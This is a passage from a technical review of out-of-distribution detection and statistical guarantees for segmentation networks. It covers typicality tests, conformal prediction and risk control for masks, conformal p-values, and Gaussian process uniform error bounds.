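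**The typical set.** An input can have a high density and still be extremely improbable. Suppose that each of the 3,072 values in a familiar image is an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the values in unfamiliar images have a standard deviation of only 0.5. The log density of an image $x$ under the familiar distribution is then a constant minus $\tfrac12\lVert x\rVert^2$.

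| | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Average of $\lVert x\rVert^2$ | 3,072 | 768 |
| Average log density, relative to the peak | −1,536 | −384 |
| Typical distance from the centre | 55.4 | 27.7 |

The unfamiliar images have a much higher density than the familiar ones, but they lie too close to the centre. Familiar images' distance from the centre has a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so the unfamiliar images' distance of 27.7 is 39 standard deviations too small. Density is highest at the centre, but the volume there is so small that almost no familiar images fall in it. Nearly all of the probability lies in a thin shell, called the typical set, at a distance of about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$.

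A typicality test therefore flags an input whose log density is unusually high or low, which would separate the two groups in this example almost perfectly. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes such a test for groups of images but reports cases where it fails. With a flow trained on photographs of celebrities, the log densities of CIFAR images overlapped so much with those of the celebrity photographs that the test could not reliably reject one without rejecting the other.

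Li and colleagues add that typicality depends on what one chooses to measure. In the Gaussian example, an image in which every value is 1 is exactly $\sqrt{3072}$ from the centre, so it passes the test. But its average value of 1 is far from typical, since the averages of familiar images have a standard deviation of about 0.02 around zero.

The models may also estimate density badly. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) illustrates this with a single Gaussian fitted to two clusters on either side of zero. The model is too simple for the data, so its peak lies at zero, where the data are rare. Fang and colleagues report that a 2021 paper by Lily Zhang and others rejects the typical-set explanation as implausible and argues that minimal estimation errors are enough to cause the failures. However, *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative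 Models* (2020) found that a more general version of the typicality test worked well in the usual experiments, and concluded that the failures do not prove that the density models are wrong. Both causes could well be at work, and they call for different remedies, a better model or a better test.

Le Lan and Dinh argue that even an exact density is not enough to identify anomalous inputs, because density depends on how the input is represented. Suppose that the brightness $x$ of a pixel is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every value has a density of 1. If the camera records $z = x^2$ instead, it captures the same information, but the density of $z$ is $1/(2x)$. A dark pixel with $x=0.1$ then has a density of 5, and a bright one with $x=0.9$ has a density of 0.56. A density detector would rate the bright pixel as more anomalous than the dark one only because the camera recorded $x^2$ rather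 than $x$.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that for nearly any ranking of inputs, some continuous and reversible re-encoding produces densities that match it. Another re-encoding can swap the densities of a normal input and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution. They agree that encodings are rarely designed to mislead detectors, but image formats and network features come from design decisions made for other purposes, so there is no particular reason for their densities to match what people consider unusual.

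The theorem also applies to flows that use the features of a segmentation network, because choosing a layer means choosing an encoding. Fishyscapes needed labelled obstacles to choose the layer.

Dividing two densities removes the dependence on encoding. If a re-encoding stretches the space around $x$ by a factor $J$, it divides both densities by $J$:

$$\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)/J}{p_{\text{out}}(x)/J} = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

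PixOOD and the segment-level detector by Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues use ratios of this kind, and both therefore depend on a guess at $p_{\text{out}}$.

The guess can matter more than the accuracy of $p_{\text{in}}$. In an example from Li and colleagues, known inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and unknown ones a Gaussian with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring inputs by the exact density of known inputs makes −2 and 2 equally suspicious and gives an AUROC of 86%. Scoring them by the ratio makes larger numbers more suspicious and gives 92%. They found a similar conflict in real features. As they made a Gaussian model of ImageNet features fit the known images less well, its AUROC on unknown images rose steadily.

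### Whether the worst case matters

The impossibility theorems rule out a detector that copes with every unknown distribution in a very large set, but not one that copes with the unknowns that usually occur. Barring sabotage, nobody places obstacles on roads to exploit a detector's blind spots. Crates, mattresses and deer end up there for reasons unrelated to a neural network's features, and they have visible features in common. This explains how RbA could catch most obstacle pixels in hidden test images without contradicting any theorem.

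But unknown objects can be difficult to detect without being adversarial. The pixels of a dark box on dark asphalt may have nearly the same features as the road. Li and colleagues did not choose their textures and iNaturalist species to defeat a particular set of components either. A detector can perform well on average over common obstacles and still miss some kinds of obstacle almost every time.

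Broad pretraining offers a second reply. A network can learn to distinguish 19 classes without representing much of what makes a deer different from a bush, but one trained on millions of varied photographs is more likely to represent those differences. Li and colleagues accept that such pretraining generally improves detection, and their results with DINOv2 show a large gain. In the theory's terms, pretraining makes it more plausible that known and unknown inputs lie some distance apart in feature space.

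Part of that gain probably comes from having seen similar objects before. Li and colleagues found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose sharply for networks first trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its pictures. This is useful for driving, because a detector that has learned about deer should be better at finding them. But the detector still relies on an assumption, in this case that whatever appears on the road resembles something in a very large collection of photographs.

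## The case that calibration on held-out images gives a guarantee in any dimension

The impossibility theorems concern inputs unlike any in the training data. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, gives a more modest guarantee. It covers inputs that resemble examples already collected, and it needs much weaker assumptions. Developers use a calibration set of labelled examples kept out of training to choose a threshold that bounds how often the result will be wrong for new examples. The bound holds for any network and for images of any size, provided that the new examples are exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that the joint distribution of all the examples does not depend on their order.

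### Why the rank of one number is enough

The most common version is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the steps for a tolerated error rate $\alpha$:

1. Choose a score $s(x,y)$ that is larger when label $y$ fits image $x$ badly. For a classifier, this can be one minus the softmax probability of $y$.
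2. Compute the score of the true label for each of the $n$ calibration images.
3. Sort these scores and use the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$, where $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$.
4. For a new image, output the set of all labels whose score is at most $\hat q$.

With 99 calibration images and an error rate of 10%, $k$ is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$. If the 90th smallest score is 0.93, the set for a new image contains every class with a softmax probability of at least 7%. The network's probabilities don't have to be accurate. If the network often gives the true class a low probability, the calibration scores are high, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger.

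The guarantee is that the set contains the true label with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Because the 99 calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, their order carries no information. The new image's score for its true label is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1st (smallest) to 100th (largest) among the 100 scores, assuming no ties. The set misses the true label only if this score is above the 90th smallest calibration score, and so ranks 91st or higher. Ten of the 100 ranks meet this condition, so the probability of a miss is 10%.

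In general, if no scores are tied, the probability of success is $k/(n+1)$, which lies between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. A calibration set can be too small to be useful. With eight images and an error rate of 10%, $k$ is 9, but there are only eight scores, so the prediction set must contain every label to keep the guarantee.

The main argument for the view that calibration works in any dimension is that the proof uses only the rank of an image's score. *Conformal link prediction for false discovery rate control* (2023) makes the same point about a related method, which it describes as reducing each observation to a single number and ranking it. A Cityscapes frame has 6.3 million values and a thermometer reading has one, but each contributes one score, and 99 examples give the same guarantee for both. Calibration therefore avoids the problem that high dimensions cause for density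 estimates.

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The exchangeability assumption applies to whole images, so 99 frames count as 99 examples even though they contain 208 million pixels. Neighbouring pixels share an object, light and camera, so counting them separately would greatly overstate the evidence.

Exchangeability fails if anything sets the new images apart, such as a change of weather or camera. Training images cannot be used for calibration, because the network has fitted them and this makes their scores too low. Developers must also choose the score without looking at the calibration set. If they try ten detectors on the calibration images and keep the one that looks best, the threshold will probably be too lenient for new images. Several of the detectors described earlier have settings that their developers chose on small validation sets, so calibrating them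 would require fresh images.

A valid set can still be useless. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise, but the sets are then large random samples of the labels. With 19 classes and an error rate of 10%, such a set would contain about 17 classes on average. High dimension can therefore make the sets less informative without changing how often they contain the true label, because a network may need a great deal of data to learn a good score from 6.3 million values.

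### Bounding the share of missed pixels

In segmentation, the true label is an entire mask, so counting a prediction as wrong because of one bad pixel would be too strict. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaces "right or wrong" with a loss, such as the share of an object's pixels that the predicted mask misses.

Suppose a network gives every pixel a probability of belonging to a tumour, and the mask includes all pixels with a probability of at least $1-\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ enlarges the mask. Let $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ be the average loss on the $n$ calibration images and let $B$ be the largest possible loss. The rule is to use the smallest $\lambda$ that satisfies

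$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha .$$

The share of a tumour's pixels that a mask misses is at most 1, so $B=1$. With 99 images and a bound of 10%, the condition becomes $0.99\,\hat R_n(\lambda) + 0.01 \le 0.10$, where the added 0.01 allows for the mask missing the new tumour entirely. The average share of missed pixels on the calibration images must therefore be at most about 9.1%. If a cut-off of 0.3 misses 10% of the pixels and a cut-off of 0.2 misses 9%, only the second meets the condition.

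The proof compares this rule with an imaginary one that also uses the loss on the new image. The imaginary rule sets $\lambda$ to the smallest value at which the average loss over all 100 images is at most 10%. This value depends on which images are in the collection but not on their order. By exchangeability, the new image is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its expected loss equals their average, which is at most 10%. The real rule counts the new image's loss as the maximum possible, so its $\lambda$ is at least as large. A larger mask never misses more pixels, so the expected loss is still at most 10%.

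Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 if the set misses the true label and 0 otherwise.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on images of polyps, which are growths in the gut, using a segmentation network called PraNet. They calibrated on 1,000 images, tested on the other 781, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. With a bound of 10%, the average share of missed pixels was 9.87%. When the loss changes smoothly with $\lambda$, their theory also gives a lower limit of $\alpha - 2B/(n+1)$, which is 9.80% here, so the result falls within the narrow range the theory predicts. But random splitting makes the calibration and test images exchangeable, so the experiment doesn't show whether images from another hospital would be exchangeable with the calibration images. The bound also applies only to the average over all images. In a similar experiment, *Macro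 Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) reports a loss of 31.9% for the worst-affected size of polyp.

The guarantee doesn't limit how many healthy pixels the mask includes, but a better network can include fewer under the same guarantee. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) describes fine-tuning PraNet with the calibration step built into the training objective. This reduced the false-positive rate by 23% to 42% on average, depending on the bound, while the expected share of missed pixels stayed at the same target.

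The proof fails if a more cautious setting can increase the loss. Suppose a developer wants to limit the share of marked pixels that are wrong. A mask of 100 pixels with 20 wrong ones has an error of 20%. A stricter cut-off might remove 40 pixels, only five of them wrong. That would leave 15 wrong pixels out of 60, an error of 25%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for some losses of this kind the rule can miss its target by almost any amount. They fix this by replacing the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one.

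*Conformal Segmentation in Industrial Surface Defect Detection with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) nevertheless claims that conformal risk control strictly controls this share. The theorem does not support that claim, although the practical error may be small. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to non-monotonic losses and puts the relevant error term for polyp masks at about 0.00007 with 500 calibration images.

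*Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation* (2024) applies the idea to full street scenes from Cityscapes by giving each pixel a set of classes rather than one. With an error bound of 5%, each set contained exactly one class, because the network's ordinary output already had an error of 4.1%. The sets can only contain the 19 known classes. None of these is correct for a crate, so a small set at one of its pixels doesn't mean that the network has recognised it.

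### Widening or shrinking a mask

Some suppliers provide only finished masks, without the probabilities behind them. Mossina and Friedrich (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Image Segmentation Using Morphological Prediction Sets*, calibrate such a mask by adding a margin around it. They use dilation, which adds every pixel directly above, below, left or right of a pixel already in the mask. Repeating it six times extends the mask by six pixels in each of those directions.

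The score of a calibration image is the number of dilations its mask needs to cover a chosen share $\tau$ of the true object. The conformal threshold is then the number of dilations to apply to every new mask. If 90 of 99 calibration images need 12 dilations or fewer, 12 dilations will cover the share $\tau$ of the object in a new image with probability at least 90%.

Mossina and Friedrich limit how often an image falls short of $\tau$, which is different from bounding the average share of missed pixels. An average of 10% can mean that one object in ten is missed completely while the rest are perfect, or that every object loses a tenth of its pixels. *Conformal Lesion Segmentation for 3D Medical Images* (2025) describes a guarantee similar to Mossina and Friedrich's for three-dimensional scans, using the network's probabilities.

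The table gives results for polyps (with PraNet) and for white blood cells and brain scans (both with a network called UniverSeg). All figures are averages over 36 random splits. The last column shows how many times larger the widened mask was than the original.

| Images | Target probability | Share of object to cover ($\tau$) | Images that reached $\tau$ | Dilations | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
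| Polyps | 90% | 90% | 90.9% | 6.1 | 1.25 |
| Polyps | 90% | 99% | 89.8% | 17.5 | 1.78 |
| Polyps | 95% | 99% | 95.5% | 58.6 | 4.14 |
| Polyps | 95% | 99.9% | 96.2% | 69.2 | 4.84 |
| White blood cells | 90% | 99% | 93.2% | 6.3 | 1.65 |
| Brain scans | 90% | 99% | 94.1% | 12.3 | 2.20 |

Coverage is close to or above the target in every row. But raising the target probability from 90% to 95% for polyps more than tripled the number of dilations, because every image gets the same margin and the hardest few images determine how wide it has to be.

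Using the network's probabilities did not always give smaller masks than dilation. For polyps, lowering the probability cut-off enlarged the mask to 1.22 times its original size at the easiest target, slightly less than dilation did. But at a target of 90% and $\tau$ of 99%, the mask grew to 8.95 times its original size, compared with 1.78 times for dilation. The cut-off had to fall so low to include the last few pixels of a polyp that it also let in noise from elsewhere in the image.

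Dilation works badly when the network misses a separate part of the object, because the margin has to grow across everything in between. Vargas, Rossi and Zuluaga (2026), in *Beyond morphological dilation*, found that missed tumour parts in brain scans drove the scores to their maximum. With 99 calibration images and a target of 90%, ten such images push the 90th smallest score to the maximum. The margin then gives almost no information about where the tumour is, even though the coverage guarantee still holds. Their method handles missed parts separately from boundary errors and expands the mask according to the network's confidence. On the BraTS 2021 brain-tumour dataset, it removed these uninformative sets in all 100 splits and kept the guarantee.

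Other papers have changed what the set contains. *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) describes a method that spreads the network's probabilities between related parts of the image before applying a cut-off. In its tests, the resulting masks overlapped the true ones better than dilation or a plain cut-off did, while keeping the required coverage. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) criticises dilation because a widened mask may contain the object but match its outline badly. It instead proposes returning several candidate masks, with a guarantee that at least one is likely to match well.

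Sometimes the greater danger is acting on healthy tissue wrongly marked by the network. In *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction*, Mossina and Friedrich (2025) therefore shrink the predicted mask, either by raising the probability cut-off or by erosion, which removes pixels from the edge. They bound a loss defined as the number of remaining false-positive pixels divided by the area of the original mask. Because that area is fixed, shrinking the mask can never raise the loss.

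They used PraNet and polyp images again, with 250 images for calibration and a target probability of 90%.

| Tolerated share of false pixels | Method | Images within tolerance | Share of mask kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No shrinking | 78.9% | 100% |
| 10% | Higher cut-off | 93.1% | 70.1% |
| 10% | Erosion | 89.7% | 57.8% |
| 1% | No shrinking | 16.5% | 100% |
| 1% | Higher cut-off | 92.6% | 53.2% |
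| 1% | Erosion | 90.2% | 27.4% |
| 0.1% | Higher cut-off | 91.4% | 47.3% |
| 0.1% | Erosion | 91.1% | 11.2% |

Both methods came close to the target or exceeded it, but they discarded many correct pixels. On average, 87.3% of the original mask was correct. At a tolerance of 1%, the false pixels removed by the higher cut-off made up about 12% of the original mask, and the correct pixels it removed made up about 35%.

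The fixed denominator also makes the guarantee weaker than it sounds. If a mask of 1,000 pixels shrinks to 20 and all 20 are wrong, they make up only 2% of the original area, so the result meets a tolerance of 5%. Mossina and Friedrich show an example in which every pixel left in the mask is false.

### Conformal p-values for unfamiliar images

The same ranking argument can turn any OOD score into a test of whether an image is familiar. For this purpose, the calibration images only have to be familiar. They need no labels and no examples of unknown objects. Let $s_i$ be the OOD score of calibration image $i$ and $s$ the score of a new image. The conformal p-value is

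$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}.$$

If three of 99 calibration images score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 4/100, or 0.04. If a detector flags every image with a p-value of 0.05 or less, it has at most a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a familiar image, because a familiar image is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 scores.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) develops the theory of such tests. The p-values bound false alarms but give no information about how many unknown images the detector catches. They would be valid even for a detector that flags images at random. Conformal prediction is compatible with the impossibility theorems because it gives no guarantee about inputs that are not exchangeable with the calibration set.

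Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) also note in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* that a valid test may have little power, meaning that it rarely flags unknown inputs. They used conformal p-values as an exploratory addition to a detector trained on artificial outliers and got promising but preliminary results on coloured digits and retinal images.

**Unlucky calibration sets.** The 5% bound applies to the average false-alarm rate over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected. With any particular set, the real rate may be higher or lower. Across sets, it follows a beta distribution. For an intended rate of 10%, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration images, 0.9 points with 999 and 0.3 points with 10,000. A developer with 99 images could therefore easily end up with a rate of 13%.

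Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, they are valid for the developer's particular calibration set. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) instead describes a search for a stricter cut-off on the ordinary p-values. With 99 calibration images, a detector that flags p-values of 0.06 or less, instead of 0.10, has a false-alarm rate of at most 10% for more than 90% of calibration sets. With this stronger guarantee, the detector catches fewer unknown images.

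**Testing many images.** As with pixels, a low false-alarm rate for whole images can still leave most alarms false. If one image in 1,000 contains an unknown object and a detector flags 5% of familiar images, about 98% of its alarms are false.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged images that are familiar. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls it at a tolerated level $q$ by adapting the cut-off to the whole batch of $m$ images. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $j$ for which the $j$-th p-value is at most $jq/m$, and flags the first $j$ images.

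With ten images and a tolerance of 10%, the cut-offs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. If the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.035 and 0.2, the first four are below their cut-offs and the fifth is above 0.05. If the remaining p-values are also above their cut-offs, the procedure flags four images. P-values this small require a large calibration set, since the smallest possible value with $n$ calibration images is $1/(n+1)$.

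Controlling the false discovery rate is difficult because all the p-values use the same calibration set. If that set contains unusually low scores, every new image looks more suspicious. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this dependence the main challenge. Bates and colleagues proved that the dependence is only positive, which is enough for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate.

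Other procedures fail, including Fisher's test, which combines the p-values to check whether a batch contains any outliers. Bates and colleagues calculate that when the batch is three times as large as the calibration set and both are large, the test's actual error rate is 20.5% instead of the nominal 5%.

The proof also requires the new images to be independent of one another. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) emphasises that the result doesn't hold when the individual test statistics depend on each other. In segmentation, treating the pixels of a frame or successive video frames as separate tests would violate this condition. The false discovery rate is also only an average, so *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) develops bounds on the share of false alarms in the batch at hand.

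### Correcting benchmark scores

Calibration can also make published comparisons between detectors more cautious. A benchmark estimates the false-positive rate from a finite number of familiar images, so the true rate may be higher. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) propose replacing the measured rate with an upper bound from Bates and colleagues. The true rate is below this bound at all thresholds at once, with a chosen probability of $1-\delta$. They call the resulting measures conformal AUROC and conformal FPR95.

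They first checked the theory on photographs of house numbers. They formed 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images each. For each set, they measured the real false-alarm rate on the remaining 520,000 or so images. The rates varied almost exactly as the beta distribution predicts.

Novello and colleagues then recalculated the AUROC of 18 detectors from OpenOOD, a benchmark for image classifiers, with $\delta = 1\%$. The correction usually lowered the AUROC by 1 to 2 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 with similar unknown classes, a nearest-neighbour detector fell from 90.7% to 89.7% and the maximum logit from 86.9% to 85.8%. These drops are modest, but the researchers point out that new methods often claim to be the best by a fraction of a point. The correction does not cover the unknown images, so the estimated share of these that a detector catches can still be too high.

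None of these experiments involved segmentation, where test sets are often much smaller. One available correction uses a standard inequality that bounds the error of a measured rate at all thresholds by $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. For $\delta=1\%$, this bound is 1.6 percentage points with 10,000 images but 16 points with 100, the size of the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation set. If each street scene counts as one example, 100 scenes are far too few to certify a low rate of false alarms per scene with this correction.

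Novello and colleagues also tried OOD scores as the score in ordinary conformal prediction. With a ResNet-18 classifier for CIFAR-10 and an error rate of 0.5%, sets based on the Mahalanobis distance contained 1.85 classes on average, compared with 2.44 for softmax. Most of the other OOD scores gave larger sets than softmax.

### Thresholds for road obstacles

Very little work applies these methods to unknown objects on roads. Searches of recent preprints found no paper that puts a conformal threshold on the score map of a road-obstacle or anomaly segmentation network. Developers still choose many settings by hand. For example, Varghese and colleagues widen their road mask by 10 pixels to avoid false alarms along kerbs, although this can hide small obstacles at the edge of the road. Mossina and Friedrich's method could calculate this margin from labelled images.

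Research on conformal prediction for driving mostly concerns familiar objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews methods that add calibrated margins to the boxes around detected objects or give each object a set of possible classes. It found only one method aimed at bad driving conditions. The methods also differ in whether they count objects the detector misses.

The closest related work, *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026), comes from robotics and describes a detector that checks a robot's camera images for signs of failure. The detector gives each image patch its own limit at each moment, equal to the patch's average score in successful demonstrations plus a margin. The method sets the margin by taking the largest deviation in each calibration demonstration and using a high quantile of these values, so each demonstration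 contributes one number, however many patches it contains.

A road detector could use the same idea. For each familiar calibration frame, a developer would record the highest OOD score anywhere in the image. With 99 frames, the threshold would be the 90th smallest of these maxima, and a new familiar frame would have at most a 10% chance of containing a false alarm. Although strict for each frame, this standard is poor for a car, because at 17 frames a second it allows false alarms in about 100 frames a minute.

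Conformal risk control could instead bound the average share of familiar pixels that the detector wrongly flags. A 1% bound requires at least 99 calibration frames. With exactly 99, the term $B/(n+1)$ already equals 1%, so the threshold would have to be high enough to produce no false alarms on those frames. With 999, the detector could wrongly flag up to 0.9% of their familiar pixels on average.

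Both thresholds limit false alarms on familiar roads. Limiting missed obstacles requires calibration images that contain labelled obstacles. To keep the average share of missed obstacle pixels at or below 5% using 99 such images, the threshold must miss an average of at most about 4% on those images. The 5% bound would then hold for new images exchangeable with the calibration images, which assumes that future obstacles resemble the ones already collected. With a weak detector, the resulting threshold could also cause many false alarms, as it did with maximum softmax probability in Jung and colleagues' experiment.

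## The case that guarantees need smooth functions and dense data

A conformal threshold bounds a system's average error rate on new images. Engineers who design controllers for robots and vehicles often want a bound on the error at every input the system can encounter. A controller acts on each estimate, and its action partly determines what the camera records next, so one bad estimate can lead to a run of unfamiliar images. Researchers in learning-based control, where part of the model is learned from data, have derived such bounds, but only for smooth functions, and the bounds are tight only where data are dense. Both conditions are harder to meet when inputs have more dimensions.

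*Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) gives an example in which a bound on the average error is useless. The system's state is a single number that grows by a factor $a > 1$ at every step unless the controller corrects it. A camera-based estimator reports the state correctly between $-r$ and $r$, except at one point $\bar x$. At that point, and everywhere outside the range, it reports zero. The average error within the range is zero, because a single point has probability zero.

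Suppose the controller has to follow a path through $\bar x$. When the system reaches $\bar x$, the estimator outputs zero, the controller fails to correct the state, and the next step moves the system to the edge of the range. From then on, the estimator outputs only zeros and the state keeps growing. With $a = 1.1$, the state is 117 times as large after 50 steps.

The example's path is chosen to hit the flaw, and a real vehicle would hardly ever land on that exact point. But a small region of large errors could have the same effect, and a low average error doesn't rule one out.

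### A bound at every input

Most bounds of this kind come from Gaussian process regression, which treats the unknown function $f$ as random. It assumes that the values of $f$ at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A function called the kernel gives the covariance between two values. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

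The covariance is close to 1 for nearby inputs and close to 0 for distant ones, and the length scale $\ell$ determines what counts as near.

The data are $N$ observations $y_i = f(x_i) + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance $\sigma_n^2$. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, and let $k_N(x)$ be the vector of kernel values between a new input $x$ and each training input. Given the data, $f(x)$ is Gaussian with mean and variance

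$$\mu_N(x) = k_N(x)^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma_N^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_N(x)^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_N(x).$$

The mean is the prediction, and the variance measures how uncertain it is. For a fixed kernel, the variance depends on where the training inputs lie but not on the values observed there. With a single observation, a length scale of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.10 at the observed input, 0.80 at a distance of 1 and 1.00 at a distance of 3. Unlike softmax confidence, this uncertainty always returns to its prior level far from the data.

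A uniform error bound turns the standard deviation into a guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|f(x) - \mu_N(x)| \le \beta\,\sigma_N(x) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ in a region } \mathbb X.$$

This bound holds for all $x$, which makes it much stronger than a bound for one input chosen in advance. If each of 10,000 inputs had a 1% chance of breaking its own bound, about 100 would break it on average.

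Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, prove a bound of nearly this form in three steps:

1. Lay a grid of $M$ points over the region, so that every input is within a distance $\tau$ of a grid point.
2. Multiply the standard deviation at each grid point by $\sqrt{2\log(M/\delta)}$. The chance that the error exceeds this bound at any grid point is then at most $\delta$.
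3. Extend the bound to the inputs between grid points with a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. This adds a small term that shrinks with $\tau$.

On a unit square, with distance measured by the larger of the two coordinate differences, a grid of 25 points puts every input within 0.1 of a grid point. For $\delta = 1\%$, the multiplier is 4.0. If the function and the prediction each change by at most 2 per unit of distance, their difference can grow by at most 0.4 between a grid point and an input 0.1 away. A grid ten times finer in each direction reduces this to 0.04 and raises the multiplier only to 5.0, because the multiplier depends on the logarithm of the number of points. The bound also includes a correction for how the standard deviation changes between grid points.

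### What the bounds assume

This proof assumes that $f$ is a random draw from a Gaussian process with the chosen kernel, and it needs a Lipschitz constant for $f$. Lederer and colleagues note that engineers can often get one from a simplified physical model, and they show how to derive one from the kernel otherwise. If the kernel is wrong, the derived constant may be wrong too.

Other bounds treat $f$ as fixed and assume that its norm, as defined by the kernel, is at most $B$. The norm is larger for functions that take larger values or vary faster. For example, a single bump $c\,k(x,x_0)$ has norm $|c|$. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) introduced an influential bound of this type for finding the maximum of an unknown function by choosing where to measure it. The bound's multiplier $\beta$ depends on the maximum information gain, which is the most that a given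 number of observations could reveal about the function.

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, report that these multipliers were so large and so hard to compute that control engineers often replaced them with a constant they chose themselves. This can work in practice, but it voids the guarantee. A very loose bound is not much use either, because a robust controller has to work for every function the bound allows, and if the bound allows too many, there may be no controller that works for all of them.

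Their remedy is to compute the multiplier from the data actually collected:

$$\beta_N = B + R\sqrt{\log\det(K+\bar\lambda I) - 2\log\delta}$$

Here $R$ limits the size of the noise, and $\bar\lambda$ is the larger of 1 and the noise variance used in the regression. With $B=2$, $R=0.1$, $\bar\lambda=1$ and $\delta=1\%$, the multiplier is 2.4 for 10,000 observations at the same input and 10.3 for 10,000 observations so far apart that their covariances are practically zero. Fiedler and colleagues also prove that the bound degrades gradually under some errors in the kernel. They concede that finding a suitable $B$ can be difficult, and they leave open how to account for kernel settings estimated from the same data.

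Those settings can change the standard deviation a great deal. In the example with one observation, increasing the length scale from 1 to 3 cuts the standard deviation from 0.80 to 0.34 at a distance of 1, with no new data. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022) warn in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* that the usual way of fitting length scales can make them too long, especially when data are few, which makes the error bounds too narrow. They start from a prior distribution over length scales, use the data to find a range that probably contains the right ones, and widen the bound to cover the whole range.

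The cost of this protection depends on dimension. If $\vartheta_i'$ and $\vartheta_i''$ are the shortest and longest plausible length scales for input $i$, their general result widens the bound by at least

$$\gamma = \sqrt{\prod_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\vartheta_i''}{\vartheta_i'}}\,.$$

When every length scale is uncertain by a factor of two, $\gamma$ is 2 for two input dimensions, 1,024 for 20 and about $10^{15}$ for 100. Capone and colleagues note that a smaller $\gamma$ is enough for some kernels, including the squared exponential.

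The smoothness assumption also fits segmentation poorly. As the edge of a car moves across a pixel, the pixel's true label jumps from "road" to "car", so the label has no Lipschitz constant. The bounds could apply to a smooth quantity, such as the share of the pixel that the car covers, but converting that share into a label would still leave border pixels uncertain.

In *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining*, Liu and Kok (2026) use chaining, which replaces the single grid with a sequence of increasingly fine approximations. Inputs with nearly the same function value share a representative, which avoids counting the same risk many times. This gives bounds on the expected maximum and minimum of the function over unseen inputs, useful for estimating, for example, how high a flood may rise. For individual inputs, they sort the training data into cells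 and set the width of each interval by the diameter of a cell.

They compared their intervals with those of earlier methods on six datasets. The score combines interval width with a penalty for missing the target coverage, and lower is better. On data from a robot arm, with a target of 99%, their best version scored 0.40, against 0.53 for Capone and colleagues' method, 0.56 for the 2019 bound by Lederer and colleagues and 1.42 for Fiedler and colleagues' bound. That dataset has 21 input features, the most of the six.

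A serious drawback of the method for individual inputs is that it can give a narrow interval to an input unlike anything in the training data. It uses the diameter of the training cell nearest to the input, however far away that cell is. The ordinary posterior standard deviation is safer in this respect.

### What dimension does

If every point in a $d$-dimensional unit cube must be within 0.1 of a grid point in each coordinate, the grid needs five values per coordinate, or $5^d$ points in total.

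| Dimensions | Grid points needed | Multiplier for $\delta = 1\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 4.0 |
| 10 | about 10 million | 6.4 |
| 100 | about $8 \times 10^{69}$ | 18.2 |

Only the proof uses the grid, so nobody has to collect data at its points. For a Cityscapes frame, which has 6.3 million values, the number of grid points has about 4.4 million digits. But the multiplier grows roughly with the square root of the dimension, so it is less than five times as large in 100 dimensions as in two.

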